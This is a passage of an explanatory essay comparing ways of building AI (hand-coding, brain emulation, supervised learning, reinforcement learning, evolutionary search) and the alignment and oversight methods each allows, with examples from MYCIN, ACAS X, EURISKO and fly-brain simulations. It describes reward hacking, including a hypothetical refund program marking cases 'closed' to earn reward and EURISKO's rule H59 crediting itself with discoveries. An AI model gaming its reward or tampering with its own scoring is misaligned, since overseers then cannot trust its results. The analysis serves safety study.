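# How the way an AI is built decides which alignment methods can be used

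## What are the main ways of building an AI, and how do they differ for alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developer intends. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the term in roughly that sense. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines it more narrowly as keeping a system's learned objectives in line with human intent. This narrower definition covers only systems that learned their objectives, and many AI systems did not. For example, programmers wrote the goals into the expert systems of the 1980s, which answered specialist questions from stored rules.

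How people can align an AI system depends on how they built it. A paradigm is a general way of building AI systems, which determines what people specify, what the system learns or copies, and by what procedure. Alignment methods act on some part of that process, so developers can't clean up the training data of a program that has none, or correct the reward of a system that never received one. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a research project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, starts from the claim that benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different paradigms, and lists about a dozen of them. The European Parliament's *How artificial intelligence works* (2019) sorts existing techniques into only two groups, "symbolic" and "data-driven". Two groups are too few for alignment, because a network trained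 to imitate human decisions and a network trained to maximise a score are both data-driven but go wrong in different ways. Five groups are enough: hand-coding, whole brain emulation, supervised learning, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search.

Four questions bring out the differences between them.

- Can people inspect the objective? The objective is whatever the building process pushes the system towards, such as a written goal, a measure of error or a reward. The finished system may pursue something else.
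- How strong is the human-data prior, the tendency towards human-like behaviour that a system has because it learned from human data?
- Where are the oversight points, the moments in building or running the system at which people can inspect it, score it, correct it or stop it?
- Can people read the internals? Working out from a system's internals what it represents and how it reaches its outputs goes by the name of interpretability.

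*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists features similar to most of these. They include whether people can identify a system's goals, whether those goals come from rules or data, how complete and frequent the supervision is, and who can modify the system once it is running. The list omits the human-data prior, perhaps because training on huge bodies of human text had only just begun to matter.

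A program that decides refund requests for a retailer could be built by any of the five routes. Each request comes with an order record and a message from the customer, and the program approves or refuses it. The retailer wants to refund people whose goods arrived late or broken, and to refuse fraudulent requests. The customer may want something else. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe the same split in digital assistants, where the user wants help and the company wants revenue. Alignment in the developer's sense means that the program does what the retailer wants.

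### Hand-coding

In a hand-coded system, people write the rules, the goals and the reasoning steps, and the machine only works out the conclusion for each case. The retailer's version might have forty rules. One rule approves any request where the carrier's record shows delivery more than ten days late and the price is under €50. Another sends a customer's third claim in a month to an employee.

An inspector can read all forty rules and trace any refusal back to the rule that produced it. A manager who thinks €50 is too low can change it to €80, and can check beforehand which of last year's requests would have had a different outcome. The purpose behind the rules is harder to find, because a rule about late parcels doesn't include the retailer's concern for honest customers. If no rule covers a case, such as a parcel that held a stranger's medicine, the system applies whatever default the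 programmer chose. Programmers can also write down an explicit goal and a search procedure for reaching it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think most systems both follow a procedure and optimise a quantity, and that the line between the two is hard to draw.

A rule that people can read may still be a bad rule. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, was a fixed set of rules, far simpler than anything people now call AI, and could be understood without interpretability research. According to Tallam, it pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, it could do so repeatedly, and two fatal crashes followed.

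### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. People write down how neurons respond to their inputs and how signals pass between them, and a scan of one person's brain fills in the rest. In a hypothetical example, a retailer copies an experienced clerk to handle refunds, without anyone writing instructions about refunds. If the copying works, the emulation has the clerk's judgement, but also the clerk's boredom and grudges.

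The simulation can record the state of every neuron at every instant, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain, but nobody knows how to translate that record into the clerk's reasons. The inspector would find it easier to ask the clerk, and to treat the answer with the same caution as anyone's account of their own motives. The manager has no setting for generosity to turn up, but can give instructions, argue, pause the simulation or restore an earlier copy. The manager can also put the same request to two identical copies, changing only the customer's name, and compare the decisions, which is impossible with human staff.

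The term "human-data prior" fits this route awkwardly, because the emulation copies a brain that produces human data instead of learning from the data. It should therefore resemble a human more closely than a system trained on such data does, though the human it resembles is one particular person.

### Supervised learning and pretraining

Supervised learning starts from examples with answers. The retailer might have 200,000 old requests and the clerks' decision on each. People choose these examples, a neural network and a way of measuring error, and the training procedure then sets the network's weights. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that determine how much each input or intermediate result contributes to the next result. A small network has thousands of weights, and the largest have far more than a billion.

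Training begins with weights that are more or less random. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "approve" for a request that the clerk refused. The loss is a number that measures how wrong this is, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Here that is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The procedure then calculates, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

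*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. If the step brings the probability of "approve" down to 0.7, the loss falls to −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Many thousands of such steps later the network agrees with the clerks most of the time, and nobody has chosen a single weight.

An inspector can read the loss, which is one line of code, and the old decisions, and so can see that the objective is to match the clerks. If the clerks were harder on customers with foreign names, a network that scores well on this objective will be harder on them too. The inspector can also read the weights, but they are a table of numbers, and no single place in it holds the policy on late parcels. The manager can correct labels or drop bad examples and train again, or require a probability of 0.6 before the program pays out, but can't edit the policy directly, as was possible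 with the forty rules.

Pretraining applies the same method to vast amounts of mostly human-made data before any training on preferences or tasks. With text, the right answer is whatever comes next in the document, so nobody has to label anything. Pretraining gives a network a human-data prior about nearly everything that people write down, while the clerks' decisions give the refund network one only about refunds.

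### Reinforcement learning

A clerk's old decision gives the network the right answer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that supervision can also carry less information, indicating only how well or badly things went. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses this kind of supervision. The system tries actions, and the training procedure changes it so that actions that receive more reward become more likely. People write the reward function (the rule or program that scores behaviour) and set up the environment, and the training procedure then produces the behaviour.

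Suppose the retailer gives the network one point for every closed case. The network starts by approving and refusing claims roughly at random. In the simplest methods, training adjusts the weights after each action to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward it earned. If 95 of 100 approvals close the case, but only 70 of 100 refusals do because the other 30 customers appeal, approving earns 0.95 points on average and refusing earns 0.70, whatever the merits of the claim. Training then drifts towards a program that approves every claim, which the retailer didn't want. In an office where customers seldom appeal and approvals sit for weeks in the finance department, training with the same reward function would drift towards a program that refuses every claim, which the retailer didn't want either.

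This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking in RL: scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Krakovna (2018), in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, treats any written objective as a proxy for what the designer prefers, which a system can maximise without meeting the actual goal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate three things that people tend to confuse: the goal inside the system, the measure outsiders use to judge its performance, and what people ultimately want. For the refund program, these might be closed cases, the error rate in a monthly audit, and customers who come back. They think the problem is often that the metric was too narrow from the start, as "closed cases" surely was, and they doubt the usual diagnosis that people relied on it too heavily.

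The problem is worse if a system can reach its own reward mechanism through its environment, a feature their survey considers. If the refund program can write to the case database, it can earn its point by setting a case's status to "closed" without deciding the case.

The inspector can read the full reward function, but it contains no hint of either drift, because both come from facts about appeals and the finance department. Logs of the program's trial decisions would be more useful. The manager can change the reward (for example, by subtracting two points for a case that reopens), stop the training, or block the program's access to the database. If the network started from random weights, it has no prior from human data, so nothing inclines it towards what a clerk would find reasonable.

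### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search makes many variants of a system, keeps the ones that score best, and varies those again. People write the fitness score and the method of variation. The retailer might start with 1,000 small programs, run each on the same month of requests, keep the 50 that closed the most cases, make 20 randomly altered copies of each, and repeat this for several hundred generations.

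Programs can game a fitness score just as they can game a reward, and a count of closed cases would favour the same blanket approvals or refusals. The boundary between the two routes is partly a matter of definition. Krakovna, reporting a discussion run jointly with the safety researcher Jan Leike, counts evolutionary strategies as part of RL, since both involve an agent, an environment and some signal of success. There are still reasons to treat them separately for oversight. Reward in the refund office arrives case by case, so people can look at which decisions earned it, whereas a fitness score rates a whole program after a month and doesn't show which habits helped it get selected.

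The search can also alter anything else allowed to vary, including the program's structure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grade systems by how far they can change themselves. Many learning systems fall in the middle because their weights change but their learning algorithm stays fixed. Few working systems can rewrite every part of their own code, because such systems become very unstable, but some kinds of evolutionary computation may become able to do so if the rules of evolution also evolve.

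When an AI is built by evolution, what developers can read depends on what evolved. If it was code, the surviving program may be only a page long and still make little sense, because nobody needed to understand it at any stage. Between generations, developers can change the fitness score or remove survivors that look wrong. They can also breed from programs that people wrote, which brings back a little human influence.

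### Systems that mix routes

For a system built by one route alone, the comparison comes out roughly like this.

| Route | Can people inspect the objective? | Human-data prior | Main oversight points | Can people read the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | Yes, if programmers stated one | None | Review of each rule, before and after release | Yes, though size makes it slow |
| Whole brain emulation | No written objective exists | Closest to human, by copying | Choice of person; instructions, pauses, restored copies | Every value, with little idea of its meaning |
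| Supervised learning | Yes: the loss and the examples | As broad as the data | Choice of data; tests before release | Only in part, through research |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes: the reward function | None from a random start | Design of the reward; scoring of actions | Only in part, through research |
| Evolutionary search | Yes: the fitness score | None from a random start | Design of the score; selection between generations | Depends on what evolves |

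Few important systems today fit in a single row. Developers pretrain a current assistant on human data, then train it with rewards, some of which come from human ratings of its answers. They then run it inside hand-written software that controls which tools it can use and when it must stop and ask. A retailer that wanted a refund program now would probably start with such an assistant and add a hard rule that refunds above €500 go to a person.

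The combination changes the answers in the table. The network that started from random weights and was rewarded for closing cases had learned nothing about what refunds are for. A pretrained network has already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness, fraud and damaged goods before reward training starts, and developers have to test how much of that learning survives. The €500 rule holds whatever the weights contain, provided that the network cannot bypass the software that enforces it.

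Mixing ways of building an AI also makes the timing of checks matter more. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a late change, made just before release, can void all the effort spent validating a system. An assistant built in stages goes through several such changes by design. A retailer who audits the pretrained model and then trains it on closed cases has not audited the version that customers will use.

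### Which paradigms safety researchers study

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), a follow-up also led by Hernández-Orallo, distinguishes paradigms of artefact from paradigms of technique. Roughly, an artefact is the kind of system that results, and a technique is the method used to build it. The refund program is one artefact built with five techniques. The distinction is useful because a safety problem can come from either. Any program that can pay out money can be defrauded, however it was built, whereas reward hacking can occur only if the technique uses something like a reward.

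The study used research and media documents from AI Topics, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to examine how safety research is distributed across artefacts and techniques. It found the research heavily weighted towards certain paradigms and "not sufficiently anticipatory" of the systems that might come next. It recommends that researchers state which artefacts and techniques a given safety issue applies to, so that the gaps become visible. The earlier survey described the suspected bias more specifically, citing a growing worry that much of the field assumed RL agents that optimise a utility function and learn by gradient descent, with separate training and testing phases.

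Those documents predate the present generation of assistants, and newer counts sort papers by topic rather than paradigm. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, and 2 were about "safety by design", which means trying to build intrinsically safe systems, such as ones with formal proofs of how they will behave. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted in 2026, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The largest topics were interpretability (657) and alignment training (457), while agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents in general, had 27.

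A paper's topic gives some indication of its paradigm, though an imperfect one. Delaney and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as turning a model's weights into human concepts, and a hand-coded system has no learned weights. Work on human feedback needs a system that learns from feedback. We can't tell from either count whether researchers have the balance wrong, because that depends on what people will be building when the research is needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) openly assumes that learning and search will stay central. Gauthier (2018), in *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, argued that anyone betting on present-day safety work should first decide how strong they think the current paradigm is.

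## If programmers write the goal by hand, can they check it?

Hand-coding gives people more to read than any other method, because everything the system does follows from text that somebody wrote. Real programs are harder to check than the forty refund rules, because they are larger and some do more than apply rules. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied rules. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, searches for the action that scores best on a written utility function, a formula that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is.

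### Rules that fire on facts

Shortliffe built MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. His *Details of the Consultation System* reports that it started with 200 rules, and it had almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

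The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and +1 (known to be true), which a medical expert attached to the rule. Facts have certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's worked example, the stored values are 1.0 for gram-negative, 0.8 for rod and 0.6 for aerobic. MYCIN treats a condition as false if its value is 0.2 or less, so all three conditions hold and the rule fires. The program takes the lowest value, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8. It then stores the conclusion in the patient's record with a certainty of 0.48, and other rules can use it, including the ones that choose drugs.

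To determine the organism's class, MYCIN works backwards. It looks up the rules that could determine the class, then the facts those rules require, and asks the doctor for any it can't work out. An auditor can use the same index to find every rule that bears on a conclusion without reading the hundreds of others. Doctors can also type "HOW" and a line number. In a session printed in *Production Rules for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, a doctor does this to find out why MYCIN concluded that a culture came from a sterile source. MYCIN responds with two rule numbers and their certainty factors, and a second "HOW" displays one of those rules.

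The rules contain no goal such as curing the patient, and they often omit the reason for a recommendation. One rule excludes five drugs, including vancomycin, whenever the diagnosis is meningitis, presumably because these drugs pass poorly from the blood into the fluid around the brain. Doctors now routinely give vancomycin for suspected bacterial meningitis because some of the bacteria have become resistant to older drugs. A maintainer could read the rule and still not know that it was out of date. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN-style rules in general have this problem, because each one condenses a model of a disease that people need in order to justify the rule or change it safely.

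### A planner with written costs

ACAS X has an explicit goal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the system to track nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, alert the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that a near mid-air collision has a large negative value, and an alert has a small negative value because it distracts the pilot. A near mid-air collision means that another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

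Long before any flight, a computer turns these costs into a table of scores. For every state *s* of an encounter and every advisory *a*, the score is, in simplified form,

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Here R is the value the programmers wrote for what happens now, and P is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s′*. The sum covers all possible next states, and taking the maximum means assuming that the best advisory follows. In flight, the system finds the entries nearest to the current situation, interpolates between them, adds some corrections, and picks the advisory with the highest score.

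Suppose the system loses 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. If staying silent carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a near collision, silence scores −10. If "climb" cuts the risk to 1 in 5,000, it scores −2 for the remaining risk and −1 for the alert, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the risk is instead 1 in 20,000 with silence and 1 in 100,000 with "climb", silence scores −0.5 and "climb" scores −1.1, so the system stays silent. Anyone who thinks a near collision is worse than 10,000 alerts can change one number and recompute the table.

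### The argument from transparency

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, imagine a bank whose mortgage program rejects applicants in a racially skewed way, although it isn't given their race. If the program is a complicated neural network or was produced by directed evolution, the bank may find it nearly impossible to learn why. If it is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a branching series of questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor districts.

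Decision trees usually learn from data, as networks do, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky are comparing the forms a finished program can take. Their argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced the program. Hand-coding has an advantage because people tend to write in forms that people can read, though researchers can sometimes extract readable rules from a trained network too.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends the comparison to logic-based systems, whose knowledge consists of statements with precise meanings. Some of these systems allow formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have done this for compilers, pacemakers and parts of operating systems, and especially for computer chips since a faulty division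 circuit cost Intel $500 million.

Muehlhauser presents all this as a common view and then lists its weaknesses. The most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, which is the main reason developers moved away from hand-coding. A proof is also only as good as the specifier's predictions of the conditions in which the system will run. Muehlhauser also doubts that a whole family of methods has a fixed degree of transparency, since transparency may depend largely on a system's size and the tools for inspecting it.

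### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

An inspector can read the penalties in ACAS X, but not the table computed from them. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) counted 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, angle and earlier advisory in the version they examined. The table contains only numbers from an optimisation, with no chain of reasoning to follow.

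They therefore began with the physics. If a pilot obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the aircraft follows a curve until it reaches that rate and then a straight line, or else stays above that path. From this they worked out the safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which an obedient pilot can never come too close to the other aircraft. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, then confirmed a statement of this shape:

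(starting conditions ∧ safe) → [(choose a safe advisory; fly)*] no near collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star lets the cycle repeat any number of times. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, which simulation can't do. It assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the system knows both positions exactly, and the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.

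The theorem applies to advisories that lie in the safe region, so the team still had to check whether the table's advisories lie there. They checked all 648 billion combinations. Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, in 97.7% of them either the table's advisory was safe or no available advisory would have met the safety conditions. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the conditions although another one would have met them.

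In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing and would have passed through the other aircraft's altitude in good time. The table issues "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and the two aircraft nearly collide about twenty seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

Most of the counterexamples are probably less serious than this. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it a few seconds later, but the first theorem assumed the pilot would follow the initial advisory forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper, allowed for one later correction. The count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot responds. Some of those may be false alarms too, since the conditions are stricter than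 they need to be.

The team calls the table check a thorough test, not a verification, because a real encounter usually falls between the points they examined. The ACAS X developers had independently found a very similar "do not climb" case by simulation, so proof wasn't the only way to find the faults. Cleaveland and colleagues later removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game between two pilots and proved that, from suitable starting positions, a safe manoeuvre always exists if the other aircraft is no more agile than the first.

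The table and the theorem disagree partly because they reflect different goals, both written by people. The costs trade near collisions against alerts, while the theorem allows no near collisions at all. Each goal can be read in a few minutes, but finding where they conflict took eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each. The lesson for alignment is that someone reading a utility function can see what the designers valued, but has to compute, or at least sample, what a planner will do about it.

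One remedy Jeannin and colleagues proposed is to check each advisory just before it reaches the pilot and replace any that falls outside the safe region. Like the €500 limit on refunds, this works no matter how the advisory was produced, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### EURISKO's highest-scoring rule

The planner in ACAS X can't alter its own costs. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976, was less restricted. It looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as circuit design and war games, and its rules could create and rewrite other rules. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), every rule had a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred rules with higher Worth.

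The method could work very well. EURISKO designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that cancelled most of the fleet's odd features, but a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

One of the first rules the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it and couldn't see why it rated so highly. When they watched it run, they found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

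Most people who read the principle behind Worth, that rules should gain credit for valuable discoveries, would approve of it, but any rule could edit the record of which rule had made each discovery. The refund program that can mark its own cases "closed" has the same weakness, and EURISKO had it without a neural network or any training by gradient descent. Lenat found the fault hard to repair because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard placed there. The team eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

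Because the program was readable, the team could trace the inflated score to one rule and describe exactly what that rule did, which is rarely possible with a trained network. But even though nobody knew the program better than they did, they learned little from first reading the rule and understood it only after watching it run.

### What the words in a goal refer to

Even if a goal is protected from tampering, it can be unclear what its terms mean inside the program. Lenat gives the example of storing the fact that the size of ships is "large". Lenat lists six possible meanings, including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the program's entries about ships take up a lot of memory. People had to choose the meaning when they entered the fact into EURISKO.

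ACAS X largely avoids the problem because its designers could define a near collision in feet. Goals in medicine are harder to define. In 1975, MYCIN described its patients, their infections and their drugs with 65 clinical parameters, and Shortliffe thought it "dubious" to assume that these covered everything clinically relevant. The retailer who wants to refund honest customers has an even harder task, since the database has no column for honesty. A programmer would have to write the goal in terms of something the database does record, such as fewer than three claims a month, instead of honesty.

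A handwritten goal is harder to check if the program can change its own concepts. EURISKO's descriptions of circuits had a field called Parts. When that field had too many entries, the program split it into several others, such as Gates and DopedRegions, and from then on no circuit had a Parts field. Suppose a designer had written the goal "use as few Parts as possible". A program that simply counted the entries in that field would now find zero for every circuit, however wasteful. Alignment researchers call this kind of mismatch an ontological crisis. EURISKO could adapt existing rules to its new fields, but few developers would want a program to reinterpret its own safety goal without supervision.

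### Too many rules to read

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that other programs lacked. Its staff have since entered millions of statements. Someone who knows Cyc's notation can read any one of them, but that isn't enough to predict what the system will conclude, because it reaches conclusions by combining statements.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. Forty rules make 780 pairs, MYCIN's later 500 make about 125,000, and a million make about 500 billion, not counting rules that interact in threes. In most pairs, the two rules are unrelated, and designers can limit interactions to some extent. Every MYCIN rule belonged to one of twelve categories, and Cyc's knowledge is divided into contexts that needn't agree with one another. These divisions make an audit easier, though the auditor then has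 to check that each statement is in the right context.

Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, asks whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would still be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes, and leaves the question open. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, and people can at least query it for the probability of any variable. Cyc is so large that it is hard to believe rules stay transparent merely because people wrote them.

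### Programs written by AI

Two obstacles held hand-coding back. People had to write every rule, and for some tasks, such as understanding a customer's message, nobody knew what rules to write. AI agents, which can now write programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, have removed much of the first obstacle. A retailer could ask an agent to write the refund program as ordinary code, then use that code instead of the agent to make decisions. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, the code would be readable.

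It would also be too long to read. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,500 hours to read 500,000 lines, more than a year of full-time work, and the agent might rewrite the program several times in that year. The names and comments in the code would help only if they were accurate, and the agent would have written those too. Another AI system could review the code, but then the retailer would have to trust that system. Even with H59, a single rule also written by a machine, experts who were looking directly at it missed its effect.

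The work on ACAS X suggests a better use of people's time. Jeannin and colleagues wrote a roughly half-page safety condition and had a computer compare the table with it, rather than trying to understand the table entry by entry. They can reuse the condition on later versions. An auditor of AI-written software could likewise write down what the program must never do, and accept the code only if it comes with a proof that a computer can check. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" build on this idea.

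Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software. In one of the best-known projects, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system, according to MIRI's essay. For ACAS X, the main effort was simplifying the arithmetic until the theorem prover could handle it. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs too, so people should have to do much less of this work.

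A proof also has to be updated when the code changes, which matters more if agents rewrite programs often. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses this problem, using ACAS X as one of its cases. The original proof used a definition of the safe region that is convenient for proofs but awkward to compute. With the paper's method, it was easy to use that proof to show safety under a second definition, which a computer can check quickly.

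People would still have to write the condition. "No refund above €500 without an employee's approval" is easy to state, and an agent could probably prove that a program meets it. But a program that refuses every request also meets it, so the retailer would need further conditions about which requests the program must approve. One of those would concern broken goods, and the program would almost certainly use a neural network to tell from a customer's message whether the goods were broken. A proof can show what the code does with the network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

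## What would copying a human brain provide?

An experienced clerk can often recognise an honest customer, even though honesty is hard to define in code. Whole brain emulation would copy that judgement into a computer without anyone having to define it. Nobody has yet emulated the complete brain of any animal, so using emulation for alignment may be decades away.

### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

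Emulating a brain requires scanning and functionalization. Scanning maps which neurons connect to which in one particular brain, and how strongly. Functionalization works out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. Both are needed to run a copy of a particular person's brain, because the scan captures only its structure and the rules aren't specific to anyone.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that describing every synapse would take about 2 petabytes. It was posted by djbinder, probably Damon Binder, whom AI Frontiers lists as a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Both leading ways of collecting the data destroy the brain. Electron microscopes can image it in slices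 30 nanometres thick, for around $100 billion. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue to about twenty times its width so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the synapses. The memo estimates that this would cost about $4 billion, assuming engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with the fastest microscopes.

The rules are of two kinds. The first kind governs how a neuron responds within milliseconds, and biologists understand it fairly well. In a simple version, neuron *i* has a voltage *v* that leaks back towards a resting level and moves up or down as signals arrive:

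τ · d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = *v*_rest − *v*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ · *s*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *s*ⱼ is the signal from neuron *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. The second kind of rule governs how the connection strengths themselves change, over minutes to weeks:

d*w*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = *F*(activity of *i* and *j*, local chemistry)

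Nobody knows *F* for the human brain. Without it, every *w* keeps its value from the scan, and since brains store lasting memories mainly by changing their connections, the emulation can't form new ones. An emulated clerk might still remember childhood and judge one refund request sensibly, but would not remember the request later or be able to learn that the limit for late parcels had changed from ten days to five. Binder expects such a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

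To find *F*, researchers would have to watch the same synapses for hours or days across an intact brain, but the methods with enough resolution to see every synapse work only on dead tissue. Learning also depends on hormones, sleep and gene activity, which the usual formulas leave out. One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then kill and examine them at set times. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't know which number of measurements is closer to what is needed.

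### Worms, flies and one very rough human brain

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* summarises the 175-page *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report. Schons argues that an emulation needs a wiring diagram, the relevant hormones and non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these.

The closest thing to a human emulation so far is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons.

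Critics of emulation often point to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years and still can't emulate it. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to study than large ones. A crawling worm twists too quickly for current software to follow its neurons, and the best recordings, made in worms held still, cover about half of them. These difficulties explain the delay, but they also mean that nobody has yet shown, even in the simplest case, that scanning plus rules produces the original animal's behaviour.

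Simulating fruit fly brains has worked better. In 2024, a team at Berkeley simulated the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fly's brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the team needed few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and set the size of each *w* to the number of synapses between two neurons times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The type of connection determined whether *w* was positive or negative. Stimulating the simulated taste neurons with "sugar" produced activity that fairly closely matched recordings from real flies feeding. According to Schons, most of the virtual brain had to stay silent to avoid interfering.

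In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a brain map that Google had made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and others. The map covers about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulated brain can now be connected to a simulated body. Within two weeks, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber.

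Mineault looked for the code behind these videos and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber video acknowledged that the system had overtrained on one song, failed on others, and made little use of what the fly "saw". The creators of other projects had trained an ordinary flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, or adjusted the wiring itself by gradient descent, and this training could account for the performance. The map records how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong or fast those synapses are, or the electrical properties of each cell.

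Flies are also a favourable case because their brains vary little between individuals and wiring determines more of their behaviour than it does in mammals, whose cortex relies more on learning. Treating all synapses as equally strong may work for a fly's feeding reflex, but in a copied human brain it would probably erase much of what distinguishes one refund clerk from another.

Schons guesses that if someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse brain emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. Binder thinks even the human emulation would be a frozen, generic brain rather than a particular person's.

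### Why copy a person?

A copy of a human brain would already have human values, so nobody would have to write its goal and risk writing the wrong one, as they would with a hand-coded system. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, treats such a copy as proof that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one. If someone ran a faster copy of you, it would outperform you and would probably still care about you and your family. Wyeth is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about the original person, and thinks that some people's copies could be almost perfectly aligned with them.

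Wyeth also suspects the converse, that it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent contains something like an emulation of that person. Wyeth argues that someone's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, so the only way to work out what they would want is to run that mind. Altruists and parents seem to be counterexamples, since they look after people they can't simulate. Wyeth accepts that a truly selfless altruist might be one, but thinks parents partly impose their own values on their children. This second claim is much weaker than the first, because a retailer needs a program that handles refunds properly and asks when unsure, which surely takes less than a complete model of the retailer.

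David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wanted to copy the brains of alignment researchers and run the copies faster. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, Dalrymple discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Dalrymple had described it as the first concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

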